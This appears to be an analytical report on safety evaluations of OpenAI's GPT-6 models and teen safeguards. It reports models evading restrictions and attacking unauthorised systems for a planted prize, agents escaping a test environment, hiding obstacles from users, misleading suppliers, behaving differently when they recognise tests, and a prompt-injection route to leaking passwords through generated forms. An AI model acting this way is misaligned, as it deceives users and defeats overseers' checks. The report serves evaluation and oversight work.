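If only successful workarounds count, a less capable model has an advantage. Luna's rate could be low because it usually respects warnings, or because its workarounds often fail. The table illustrates both possibilities with invented figures for attempts and successes.

| Illustrative case | Cases in which the model tries a workaround | Attempts that succeed | Failure rate on the test |
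|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45% | 60% | 27% |
| October Luna, if it is more restrained | 26.5% | 60% | 15.9% |
| October Luna, if it is less able | 45% | 35.3% | 15.9% |

Lower ability is a poor explanation for Luna's improvement over GPT-5.6 Luna. The new Luna would have to be much worse at finding workarounds, yet the September Luna scored higher on standard tests of ability.

A higher failure rate for Luna is a better explanation for the gap between Luna and Sol. OpenAI built another test after its agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. It set models very hard hacking exercises and planted an easier prize in nearby systems that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those systems in 59.6% of cases and got the prize in 53.0%, so 89% of its attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 Luna attacked in 19.7% of cases and got the prize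 in 9.9%, so about half of its attempts succeeded. None of the GPT-6 models tried to attack. If Luna's workarounds in Respecting Warnings also fail more often than Sol's, counting only successes makes Luna look more obedient than it is. The September Auto-Review result fits this, since Luna was the only GPT-6 model that tried to get round the check.

A different September test suggests that some of Luna's restraint is real. OpenAI gave the models a browsing task without an internet connection and left them a simulated message board to find, with instructions to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. Luna found the board in 76% of runs, compared with at least 96% for the other models, so it may explore less. But when it found the board, it never posted a message or followed an instruction. GPT-6 Sol tried to communicate in 26% of the runs in which it found the board, and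 took the unauthorised action in 11%.

OpenAI raised a similar question about Astra. When it gave Astra a simulated year to finish its tasks, the failure rate on Respecting Warnings fell slightly, to 15.0%. OpenAI cautioned that this "may reflect reduced engagement". For Luna, OpenAI could largely answer the question by publishing attempts and successes separately, along with how often each model finishes the same tasks without any restrictions.

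### Honesty about obstacles

In the Broken Search Tool test, OpenAI gives the model a task that would normally require a search, makes the search tool unavailable, and checks whether the model's final message discloses this. If a user asks for tonight's train times, for example, the model should reply that it couldn't search. It fails if it gives times from memory as though it had looked them up, even if the times are right.

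GPT-5.6 Sol failed this test 77.8% of the time at maximum effort. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol, which puts GPT-6 Sol's failure rate at about 5% if both figures come from the same version of the test. Luna improved less, with GPT-5.6 Luna failing nearly three times as often as GPT-6 Luna.

Blocker Deception seems to cover obstacles more generally. A blocker is anything that stops a job, such as a missing file or a password the model doesn't have. The test probably checks whether the model tells the user what stopped it, judging by the test's name and OpenAI's later comments about models that leave known obstacles out of their reports. 杨 reported that the October models deceive users less than the GPT-5.6 models did, but gave no figure for this test.

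OpenAI replaced Coding Deception, a test it had used in September, with Blocker Deception. Coding Deception counts misleading statements in reports on programming work, such as claiming to have checked code that the model never ran. GPT-5.6 Sol misled users nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol on that test, and GPT-5.6 Luna more than three times as often as GPT-6 Luna. A test that isn't limited to programming would suit a chatbot better, but its results can't show whether adapting the models for chat changed their honesty unless OpenAI also runs it on the September versions.

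These tests all concern honesty towards the user. A model can also deceive other people on the user's behalf. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the September Sol ran a simulated vending business, where it misled suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for.

### How closely the tests resemble ChatGPT

OpenAI ran Respecting Warnings, which mostly simulates low-stakes situations, at the highest reasoning effort and without system-level controls. Few ChatGPT conversations take place under those conditions.

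Longer reasoning gives a model more time both to find a workaround and to consider whether it should use one, so the failure rates at Instant could be higher or lower than 28% for Sol and 15.9% for Luna.

Leaving out the outer controls probably makes the models look worse than they are in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks many of its controls would plausibly stop the workarounds in this test. It also ran the September honesty tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage deception. Instructions like these can make a large difference. In simulated workplaces, GPT-5.6 Luna caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, in 19.7% of tasks, but the rate fell to 7.2% when OpenAI gave it a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation.

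Because the tasks are mostly low-stakes, the results are limited as evidence about serious misconduct. They can't show whether a model that breaks a minor rule to finish a job would also break one that prevents serious harm.

The settings are also unlike most conversations. Auto-Review is part of Codex, where people don't use the October models. When someone asks ChatGPT for a lamb recipe, there is no restriction for it to evade. The tests are more relevant when ChatGPT searches the web, reads files or uses connected apps. For example, a website might block it from reading an article the user wants summarised, and it would then have to decide whether to look for an unauthorised copy.

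Broken Search Tool is the task closest to everyday use, because searches sometimes fail for ordinary reasons. As OpenAI described it in September, the test checks only whether the model admits the problem in its final message, so a model could pass by mentioning it in the last line. If a search fails after ChatGPT has begun its answer, the user may already have read a confident opening.

OpenAI uses a more realistic test for Codex. It takes real tasks that its employees gave to earlier models, has a new model produce the next response, and uses another model to simulate the tools. A monitor then checks for misconduct. In 50,319 such tasks, the September GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags (0.083%) for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, compared with 66 (0.131%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flags are independent, chance alone would produce a gap this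 large about one time in 50. Milder flags were far more common, but they also fell, from 19.67% of tasks to 14.80%.

These rates don't contradict the 28% on Respecting Warnings, because most real tasks don't involve a restriction that the model has an incentive to evade. For the same reason, 28% isn't the share of ordinary jobs in which Sol disobeys. Replaying ordinary ChatGPT conversations in the same way would be better evidence about the October models than simulated office work is.

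### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. 杨 reported OpenAI's warning that this becomes more common as models become more intelligent, and that in many cases models excuse their misconduct by saying the scenario is artificial. In the salary example, the model might reason that taking the figures harms nobody because the company, the folder and the lock are all invented.

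The model's failure rate on the test is too high if the same model would respect a real company's lock. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, by Abdelnabi and Salem, describes this effect, in which models that notice a test may comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. But they may also focus on passing, which would make the failure rate too low. In experiments described in Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), removing models' awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it, which fits the second possibility.

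The same score is consistent with either bias. Suppose that Sol recognises half of the cases as tests and fails 28% overall. It might fail 40% of the cases it recognises and 16% of the others, or the rates might be 10% and 46%. In the first example, Sol would probably behave better in real use than its score suggests, while in the second it would behave much worse.

The direction of the bias seems to depend on what the model thinks the test is for. It has a reason to finish the task by any route if it thinks its skill is being tested, but a reason to stop at the lock if it suspects a safety test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes these two beliefs in the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model. The model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when it treated the test as one of ability in its reasoning.

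OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found something similar a month after the October release. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared how six models behaved in tests involving warnings, restrictions and obstacles with how they behaved in comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about a test's purpose. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose or a wrong one moved its results substantially in opposite directions.

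This is probably the best reason to think that the 28% and 15.9% figures overstate how readily the October models get round restrictions. But the comparison depends on how well the researchers matched the tests to real situations. If the real situations were easier, a model would do better in them even if it never recognised a test.

Other models can react differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, on a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but only 7% when peralice added one line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line only reduced the rate from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice called it very tentative. The result is compatible with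 the OpenAI study, because the added line gave the model a hint about the test's purpose. It also suggests that an effect can be negligible in one version of a model and large in the next.

The same doubt therefore applies to comparisons between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. If October Sol recognises more tests than GPT-5.6 Sol did, that could explain some of the fall from 34% to 28%, or could have hidden a larger fall. In the replayed Codex tasks, the September Sol's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 4.76% of cases, up from 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which it found signs of this awareness, the new model still had about 37% fewer serious flags. Awareness is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement in Codex, at least if it shows up in the models' written reasoning.

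Models may not always write that they suspect they are being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* looks for this unwritten awareness in models' internal activity, and warns that monitoring their output will miss it. GPT-6 Sol also has somewhat more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI asked both models to follow rules in that reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters, GPT-6 Sol succeeded in 23.2% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, at similar lengths.

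Running the tests at the highest effort may make the problem worse. Apollo Research, a company that studies deception in AI models, found signs of awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at the xhigh effort setting and 50.6% at maximum. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. Astra isn't one of the October models, but Respecting Warnings also tested those at the highest effort.

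More realistic tests would help, and the survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* includes them among its remedies. OpenAI's Codex replays are fairly realistic by one measure. OpenAI showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one real and one replayed with Astra, and asked which was real. The judge chose the replay 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

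A model that excuses its misbehavior on the grounds that a scenario is artificial is safe only if it never mistakes a real situation for a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Astra, noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before doing things they had no permission to do. A lower failure rate is therefore more reassuring if the model also stops making this excuse.

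### Results for later models

OpenAI continued to use these tests after the October release. Its addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra covers Auto-Review, warnings and the hacking exercises with a planted prize, while the October card's section on restrictions covers only the first two. The hacking exercises are more relevant to Terra, a model for Work and Codex, than to models used mostly for conversation.

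Blocker Deception appears again in OpenAI's November card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the alignment tests, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. If GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra on warnings, it is more obedient than the October version of Sol. The worse reporting shows that obedience and honesty don't necessarily improve together. For example, a model can stay out of a locked folder as instructed, then hand over a budget without mentioning that the salaries are missing.

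GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the similar alignment scores were bad news. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time and models to become harder to keep aligned, so a score that stays level "indicate[s] we are losing ground".

That conclusion follows if awareness makes models look better than they are. In the study by Hsu and Arnesen, models looked worse in tests than in real use, so more awareness could conceivably have lowered the newer models' scores. OpenAI has said it is starting to track the difference between tests and real use directly. Until it publishes that difference for each new model, an unchanged score could hide either an improvement or a decline.

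## Safeguards for interactive answers

OpenAI has described what Intelligent UI can do in more detail than how it keeps interactive answers safe. GPT-6 builds these answers from ready-made components, which should prevent some kinds of harm. But OpenAI's release note describes no safeguard specific to interactive answers, and none of the test headings in the October card mentions them. OpenAI may still have included them in tests with more general names. The three cases below (a wrong formula, an intrusive form and a slanted layout) are inferences from how such interfaces work, not reported incidents.

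### Ready-made components or new code

A component library is a set of interface parts, such as number fields, sliders, buttons and charts, that developers write and test in advance. The model then specifies which parts to use and what to put in them. For a bill splitter, it might specify one number field for the bill, another for the number of people, and a line that shows the first divided by the second. Wheatley reported that GPT-6 works from such a library. According to press reports of OpenAI's launch post, a compiler (a program that translates instructions from one form into another) displays the components as the model generates them.

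A company can also let the model write a new program for each answer and run it. Google did this in 2025 with a Gemini feature called dynamic view, in which the model designs and codes an interface to suit the question. This is more flexible than using ready-made parts, but it is also riskier, because a new program might send whatever the user types to another website or show a convincing copy of a bank's login page. Companies that run such code normally confine it to a sandbox that blocks network access and other dangerous actions.

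| Design | What the model supplies | What the design can prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tool | Content only | Broken buttons, wrong scoring | A false statement in the content |
| Component library | Choice of parts, labels, content and perhaps formulas | Actions that no component can perform | A wrong formula, an intrusive question, a misleading label |
| New code | The whole program | Only what the sandbox blocks | Almost anything else |

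ChatGPT's flashcards, which OpenAI introduced two weeks before Intelligent UI, are probably close to a fixed tool. Users flip a card, mark whether they knew the answer and shuffle the deck, and those controls can be the same for French verbs and anatomy.

It is less clear how the calculators and games in Intelligent UI work. OpenAI's note lists calculators, bill splitters and games together as tools people can use directly in the conversation, and doesn't say whether the model writes code for any of them. A bill splitter needs only a few fields and one formula, so a component library is enough. A game is harder, since even noughts and crosses needs rules for whose turn it is, which squares are free and when somebody has won. OpenAI could have built game components in advance, given the model a restricted language for writing rules, or allowed it to write ordinary code for games. The use of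 a compiler doesn't settle the question, since compilers translate ordinary code too.

A component library protects users only from things its components can't do. If no component can contact an outside website, a generated form can't either, whatever the model generates. If GPT-6 writes its own code for some answers, their safety depends on a sandbox, and OpenAI's note doesn't mention one.

Displaying components as the model generates them may cause another problem, because GPT-6 can start to answer before it has finished searching. Suppose a savings calculator appears with an interest rate of 5%, and a search then finds that the user's bank pays 3.8%. If ChatGPT changes the rate in the calculator, it might overwrite a number the user has just typed. If it only corrects the rate in text below the calculator, the user may keep working with the wrong rate.

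### What OpenAI trained and graded

OpenAI said it trained GPT-6 to recognise when an answer needs a visual layout and to turn that answer into something the user can explore and operate, according to *OpenAI全面上线GPT-6并推出智能界面，聊天框变身应用生成器* (梁卡尔, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Press reports of the launch post say OpenAI also graded the answers for clarity, usefulness and completeness, and for whether the model recognised when plain text was enough.

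These are measures of quality, but they overlap a little with safety. A grader checking for completeness might notice that a medicine chart lacks a warning, and one checking for clarity might object to a slider that doesn't say whether it shows pounds or kilograms. Teaching the model when to use plain text also helps, because plain-text answers avoid the risk of a faulty calculator.

In other cases the two goals conflict. A form with more questions can look more complete, even if some of them are unnecessary. A comparison with one option in a large green box may be clearer than a plain table, but also more likely to push people towards that option. A calculator with a wrong formula can look exactly like a correct one. Unless somebody measures safety separately, training for clarity and completeness could make some of these problems worse.

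The press reports don't say whether OpenAI had people or other models use the interactive tools before grading them. This matters because a grader who sees only a picture of the finished answer can't test its buttons. A tool with three sliders, each with ten positions, has 1,000 possible combinations, and a picture shows one of them.

Research on Google's system has a similar limitation. Google's researchers reported in 2025 that people preferred its generated interfaces to ordinary text answers by a large margin, if they ignored how long the interfaces took to build. The researchers also acknowledged occasional inaccuracies. A preference test is weak evidence that an interface's numbers are right, especially if the raters have no reason to check them.

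The October card's tests of harmful content could cover interactive answers if OpenAI ran them with the feature switched on and the grader read every part of each reply, including text the user sees only after pressing a button, like the extra detail in OpenAI's bicycle example. The classifiers that check ChatGPT's replies can also check hidden text as easily as visible text, provided OpenAI passes it to them. OpenAI could confirm this fairly easily.

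### A calculator with a wrong formula

Suppose a user wants to know how much she will have if she saves $200 a month at 5% annual interest, and ChatGPT builds her a savings calculator. Each deposit earns interest only after she makes it. If she deposits *d* at the end of each month for *n* months at a monthly interest rate *r*, she will have *d* × ((1 + *r*)ⁿ − 1) / *r*.

A plausible mistake is to add up all the deposits and apply the interest as though she had paid them all in on the first day. The table shows the results of both formulas.

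| Years of saving | Total deposits | Correct result | Result with the wrong formula | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,400 | $2,456 | $2,520 | 3% |
| 10 | $24,000 | $31,056 | $39,093 | 26% |
| 20 | $48,000 | $82,207 | $127,358 | 55% |

The mistake is hard to notice. The result rises, as it should, when she saves more, saves for longer or enters a higher rate. If she tries a rate of zero, the calculator correctly returns the total of her deposits. If she tries one year, the answer looks about right. The error becomes large only over the long periods that people use savings calculators to plan for.

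A language model can make the same mistake in a written answer, but that answer usually shows some of the working, and the mistake applies to one set of numbers. The calculator repeats the mistake for every set of numbers she enters and may never show the formula. She might also trust the calculator more, since most of those she has used came from a bank or software company that had tested them.

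The component library prevents this mistake only if it includes a complete savings calculator with a formula that OpenAI's developers have checked. The model could then still enter the wrong rate, but it couldn't get the formula wrong. If the library supplies only the fields and the model writes the formula, the calculator will work smoothly but may give wrong results. OpenAI's example of a lamb roast recipe that adjusts to the number of guests has the same weakness. Twice as many guests need about twice as much meat, but a tool that also doubled the oven time could overcook it.

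OpenAI's accuracy tests may miss such errors. If the calculator opens with no numbers in it, a grader looking for false statements may find none. The grader would have to enter numbers and work out the answer independently.

This is one of the easier safety problems to test. OpenAI could ask GPT-6 for calculators for common purposes, enter random numbers and compare the results with those of trusted software. If 300 randomly chosen calculators all gave correct results, the true share of faulty ones would probably be below 1%. But 梁卡尔 put ChatGPT's audience at over 1.2 billion people a week. If 1% of them asked for a calculator each week, a 1% fault rate would still leave about 120,000 people a week with a faulty one. Most of the mistakes would be trivial, but some would concern mortgages, taxes or doses of medicine.

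Users can partly protect themselves by asking ChatGPT to write out the formula and work through one example. For an important decision, they should also try the same numbers in a calculator from another source.

### A form that asks for too much

Suppose a father asks whether he qualifies for help with childcare costs. ChatGPT needs his approximate location, his income and his children's ages. It builds a form with fields for those details, but also for his full name, date of birth and national identity number, because the official application forms in its training data include those fields.

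If a form in an interactive answer has a box for an identity number, a user may fill it in even though nobody intended to collect the number and ChatGPT has no use for it. People are used to filling in every box on a form, and an empty one suggests that the result will be wrong or incomplete. In an ordinary conversation, the user would probably never have thought to mention the number.

A simple tool such as a bill splitter could do all its arithmetic on the user's device. But if a user asks "What if I worked one day less?", the model probably needs the details they entered, which then become part of the conversation. OpenAI doesn't explain in its note when this happens, or whether it keeps details that a user types into a form and then deletes.

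OpenAI has been more specific about other features. When it let shoppers see how clothes would look on them, it said that ChatGPT saves their selfie for later use and told them where to delete it. On 20 October it also introduced locked chats, which hide a conversation behind a PIN. Locking a chat would stop someone who borrows the father's phone from finding his identity number in the chat history. It doesn't change the user's settings for data retention and model improvement, so it wouldn't affect what OpenAI keeps.

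An outside attacker could also hide instructions in a web page telling the model to add a password field to the form. Hidden instructions sometimes worked in OpenAI's prompt-injection tests. A component library might not stop this, since a password field is just a text box with a particular label. The attacker would still need to get the password out, for example by having the model put it into a web address and open it. The attack therefore has to get past more than one protection, but the form makes one step easier because the user types in the password.

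The risk grows when ChatGPT can act in other services. 梁卡尔 warned that once a generated interface connects to outside systems, a model's mistake can become a real action. He told businesses to guard against unauthorised access, data leaks and prompt injection, and recommended identity checks, separation between sessions and a sandbox. The advice is sensible, but it isn't evidence that GPT-6's forms have leaked anything. OpenAI doesn't say in its note that buttons in Intelligent UI can take actions in connected apps.

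Since 29 September, plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other companies' services, have been able to show their own panels and forms. OpenAI says plugins still require the usual account connections and workspace permissions. A plugin's developer decides in advance what information its form collects, so OpenAI or an employer can review the form before anyone uses it. GPT-6, by contrast, may design a form that nobody has seen until seconds before the user fills it in.

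OpenAI could build the rules into the components. The compiler could block fields for passwords, card numbers or identity numbers, and each form could state whether its contents leave the user's device. A filter that checked only for particular words might miss a field that the model labelled "the code you use to log in", so a second model would probably have to check what information each field collects. OpenAI may already do some of this, but its release note doesn't mention it.

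### A layout that steers a choice

Layouts affect decisions even when all the information in them is true. People tend to choose options that come first, stand out or are already selected. For example, if a user asks ChatGPT to compare three two-year phone contracts and it shows them as cards in order of monthly price, the user may be more likely to choose the first one.

| Contract | Monthly price | Upfront cost | Total over 24 months |
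|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 | $300 | $780 |
| B | $28 | $0 | $672 |
| C | $35 | $0 | $840 |

Contract A is listed first. If its card is also larger, has a "Best value" label and shows the upfront cost only when the user presses "Details", many people will choose it and pay $108 more than they would for B. The label is the only false statement on the screen, and without it the screen would pass a test for factual errors.

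ChatGPT could also recommend the wrong contract in writing, but a written recommendation usually comes with a reason, such as "A has the lowest monthly price", and the user can see that this ignores the upfront cost. The order and size of the cards influence her without a stated reason that she could question, and she may not realise that the model made a recommendation.

Some steering is unavoidable, because one of the contracts has to come first. It can also be helpful. If the user said she wanted to spend as little as possible over two years, ChatGPT should put B at the top and explain why. Steering becomes a problem when the layout favours an option for reasons unrelated to what she asked for. This could happen because the model learned from shopping sites that use such layouts to sell things, or because a company planted instructions on a page that ChatGPT reads.

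Testers can check interactive answers for bias by changing details that shouldn't matter. They could give the model three equally good contracts, swap the companies' names between them at random, and record which company gets the first or largest card. In 300 trials, each company should get that card about 100 times, and chance would usually keep the number between 84 and 116. A company that got it 150 times would be getting an advantage from its name. A second test could show one group of people the facts as text and another group the same facts as an interactive comparison, then count how many in each group chose the cheapest contract.

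Both tests would be useful for ChatGPT's shopping features, which OpenAI is developing. Since 1 October, product listings for clothes and accessories have had a "Try on" button, and users can save products as favourites. OpenAI designed those controls itself, so outsiders can examine them once and describe them. They can't do this for generated comparisons, because two people who ask similar questions may get different layouts.

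### What users and administrators can control

Users who don't want an interactive answer can presumably ask for plain text, although they may have to repeat the request in each new conversation. Selecting the Pro option also avoids interactive answers, but it is expensive and changes the model as well as the format.

ChatGPT on the web also reportedly has a setting called "Layout and visuals". OpenAI doesn't mention it in its release note, so it is unclear whether the setting turns interactive answers off or only makes them less common, and whether it applies in the phone apps. The setting can't correct the model's mistakes. A wrong savings formula would still give a wrong answer in text, though the user would have a better chance of seeing how ChatGPT reached it.

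OpenAI says that "Enterprise availability depends on workspace admin settings", which applies to both GPT-6 and Intelligent UI. An administrator may therefore be able to block the whole update but not to allow GPT-6 while switching off its forms. A hospital might want GPT-6 without the forms, so that staff could ask it questions without being invited to type patients' details into an unapproved form. The note mentions no similar setting for Business workspaces or families.

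Two days later, OpenAI gave clearer instructions for composer predictions, a much smaller feature that suggests a user's next message in Codex. OpenAI limited the feature to adults, named the switch that turns it off and explained that accepting a suggestion doesn't send it. The note on Intelligent UI doesn't name a switch or give a minimum age. Teenagers may be more willing than adults to fill in a form because a friendly chatbot produced it, so a switch for parents would be a reasonable addition.

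## What outside testers and users found

On 7 October, the day OpenAI began moving ChatGPT conversations to GPT-6, the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. Its testers had finished their work nine days earlier, so they did not use the October models. Their results are mainly evidence about the safeguards around the model, such as parental alerts and age checks. There seems to be very little independent evidence about the safety of the October models themselves.

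### A before-and-after test

ChatGPT for Teens is a mode of ChatGPT with its own instructions, classifiers and interface features, but not its own model. OpenAI automatically uses this mode for anyone it knows or predicts to be under 18, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, published on 18 August.

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had spent weeks testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts when the mode appeared, so it repeated the same prompts afterwards. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from 13 July to 17 August and half from 25 August to 28 September.

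The Institute doesn't name the models it tested, but OpenAI's release dates narrow them down. OpenAI added the August GPT-5.6 models to ChatGPT on 6 August, so testers probably used GPT-5.5 Instant for most of the first period and the August models throughout the second. The September models went on sale during the last week of testing, but they weren't available in ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

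OpenAI changed both the model and the teen settings between the two rounds, and the Institute acknowledges that it can't separate their effects. Running the same prompts on adult accounts in both periods would have helped. If the adult replies had changed in the same way, the new model would have been the more likely cause.

The study has other limits. The Institute tested only from the San Francisco area, left out voice and image generation, and didn't measure how often its scorers agreed. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). That funding could be a reason to go easy on OpenAI, but the study was still critical of the company.

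### Replies to teenagers in crisis

Three psychiatrists judged that 201 of the Institute's 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers then sent them from accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| What the reply did | Before teen mode | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Mentioned a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
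| Did at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The widely reported finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four crisis referrals comes from its 74% referral rate. That rate is only three points lower than before, a difference of about six prompts, which could easily be chance. The ten-point fall in how often it gave hotlines is harder to explain by chance.

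The changes varied widely by subject, which the averages don't show. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. For suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88% to 77%, though the share with any resource stayed at 88%. Changes as abrupt as the one for depression suggest that OpenAI changed an instruction or that the new model had a different tendency.

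The Institute's clinicians thought much of the newer advice was sound, even without a hotline number, and sometimes better than before. For example, ChatGPT refused to help a girl hide an eating disorder from her mother and recognised that her fluttering heartbeat was dangerous. But only 13% of the newer replies included a question, while almost all of the earlier ones had, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger. The newer replies were also about half as long but harder to read, at roughly a tenth-grade level instead of an eighth-grade level.

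OpenAI disputes the referral result. It said larger-scale data showed more hotline resources appearing for under-18 users during the same period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both findings could be right, because the number of hotline messages would rise if more teenagers used ChatGPT or discussed a crisis, even if ChatGPT were less likely to show a hotline in response to any one serious message. Settling this would require OpenAI to publish the share of serious conversations in which ChatGPT showed a hotline.

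### Parental alerts

OpenAI says it can alert a parent when a teenager's conversations suggest a serious risk, if the two have linked their accounts. To find out what triggers an alert, the Institute created more than a dozen new linked accounts. Testers posed as four teenagers in crisis and talked openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert.

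The Institute's longer tests produced four alerts. The two before the August launch came three hours and three days after the first serious message, while the two after the launch each came within an hour. The later alerts didn't include the time of the conversation, and no more followed when testers kept writing about the same subjects.

OpenAI objected that the testers hadn't waited for the accounts to finish linking. A spokesperson told NPR that linking takes several hours (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026). The Institute said it takes about three hours and noted that OpenAI added the waiting requirement to its help page only after reviewing a draft of the assessment. Some test accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts.

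The Institute doesn't say how many accounts had been linked long enough, and the number makes a big difference. If only three had been, the absence of alerts would be compatible with a system that alerts parents up to about 63% of the time. With 13, the limit would be about 21%.

The Institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history of sensitive conversations than on how serious any one message is. That is possible, but the accounts with weeks of history had presumably also been linked for weeks, so a delay in activating alerts could also explain some of the results. A better test would be to link an account, use it for homework for two weeks, and then have one explicit conversation about suicide.

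A missing alert may not be a mistake. One of the invented teenagers lived with an abusive father and wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. A careful reviewer might look for other help before alerting him. Her case doesn't excuse the missing alerts on the other accounts. If OpenAI is right about the delay, a parent who links an account in the evening may have no working alerts until late that night.

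### Age checks and study controls

The Institute also tested how ChatGPT handles teenagers who register as adults. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts with a stated age of 19, mentioning subjects such as middle-school homework and puberty. The testers eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but the accounts never moved to teen mode.

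OpenAI told Fried that its age prediction deliberately uses several signals and can take up to two weeks. During that time, it said, users get some extra protection, though less than in the teen mode. A seven-day test shows that a 13-year-old could spend at least a week outside the teen mode, though not that the system would have failed on day 14. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, an account from within the Institute, Fowler (2026) argued that a week is too long.

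The dispute over study controls is partly about their purpose. Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats begin in a tutoring mode, but a teenager can leave it by deleting "@study" from the message box. OpenAI said it intended this flexibility. The Institute accepts that the help page describes the feature accurately, so its complaint is that parents will expect a control that teenagers can't turn off.

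When testers asked for a finished assignment with the tutoring mode off, ChatGPT suggested the mode in 91% of 80 cases but did the assignment in all of them. Before the launch, it had done about 80% of assignments. Quiet Hours, which are supposed to lock teenagers out completely, stopped working when testers changed the device's time zone.

### Roleplay and friendship

ChatGPT refused all the Institute's explicit requests for sexual or romantic roleplay, before and after the launch. It was less consistent when the relationship was only implied. When a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as the tester's partner. It also said it wouldn't act out a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, then began the scene in the next sentence.

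The Institute tested ChatGPT on friendship with 168 prompts and found the replies mostly the same as before. When a tester wrote that friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it told her, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media thought parents would take OpenAI's announcement to mean that ChatGPT wouldn't act like their child's friend (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

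The Institute applied a broader standard than OpenAI's own test of emotional reliance, which the August models passed more than 92% of the time. The Institute objected when ChatGPT named a favourite colour or said it was glad to chat, which OpenAI's grader might reasonably allow. ChatGPT also told a child that she didn't need to talk to it less, which is closer to what OpenAI's test should catch.

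### What carries over to GPT-6

The Institute's findings about systems that OpenAI can keep when it changes the model are more likely to apply to the October models.

| Finding from August and September | Main cause | Likely to apply in October? |
|---|---|---|
| New accounts produced no parental alerts | Alert system | Yes, unless OpenAI changed the alerts |
| Adult accounts didn't move to the teen mode | Age prediction | Yes, at least during the first week |
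| Teenagers could get round Study Hours and Quiet Hours | Interface | Yes, unless OpenAI changed the controls |
| Fewer hotlines and safety questions | Model and teen instructions | Unclear |
| Friend-like replies | Model and teen instructions | Probably, since both models did worse on emotional reliance |
| Refusal of explicit sexual roleplay | Model, instructions and possibly a classifier | Unclear, especially for Luna |

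The friendship prompts would therefore be particularly useful to repeat. Common Sense Media doesn't seem to have published a retest, however.

OpenAI has since announced other changes. *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on 30 October that ChatGPT would give teenagers less information about weapons and security systems, with the rollout due to begin within weeks. Those rules address a different problem from missed alerts or friend-like replies. OpenAI also plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). That report could be more useful here if it includes how often alerts reach parents and how many serious conversations produce no alert.

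### Outside evidence on the October models

By early December, news outlets did not seem to have covered any independent safety test, red-team report or systematic collection of user complaints about the October models in ChatGPT. Smaller studies may exist. Outsiders have had only two months to test the models, and had three weeks to test Luna before OpenAI updated it on 29 October.

Tests of the September models are probably the closest substitute. If the September Sol misled suppliers in Andon Labs' simulated business, the October Sol may have some of the same tendency. But OpenAI adapted the October version for conversation, so the business test is weak evidence of how it would talk to a lonely teenager.

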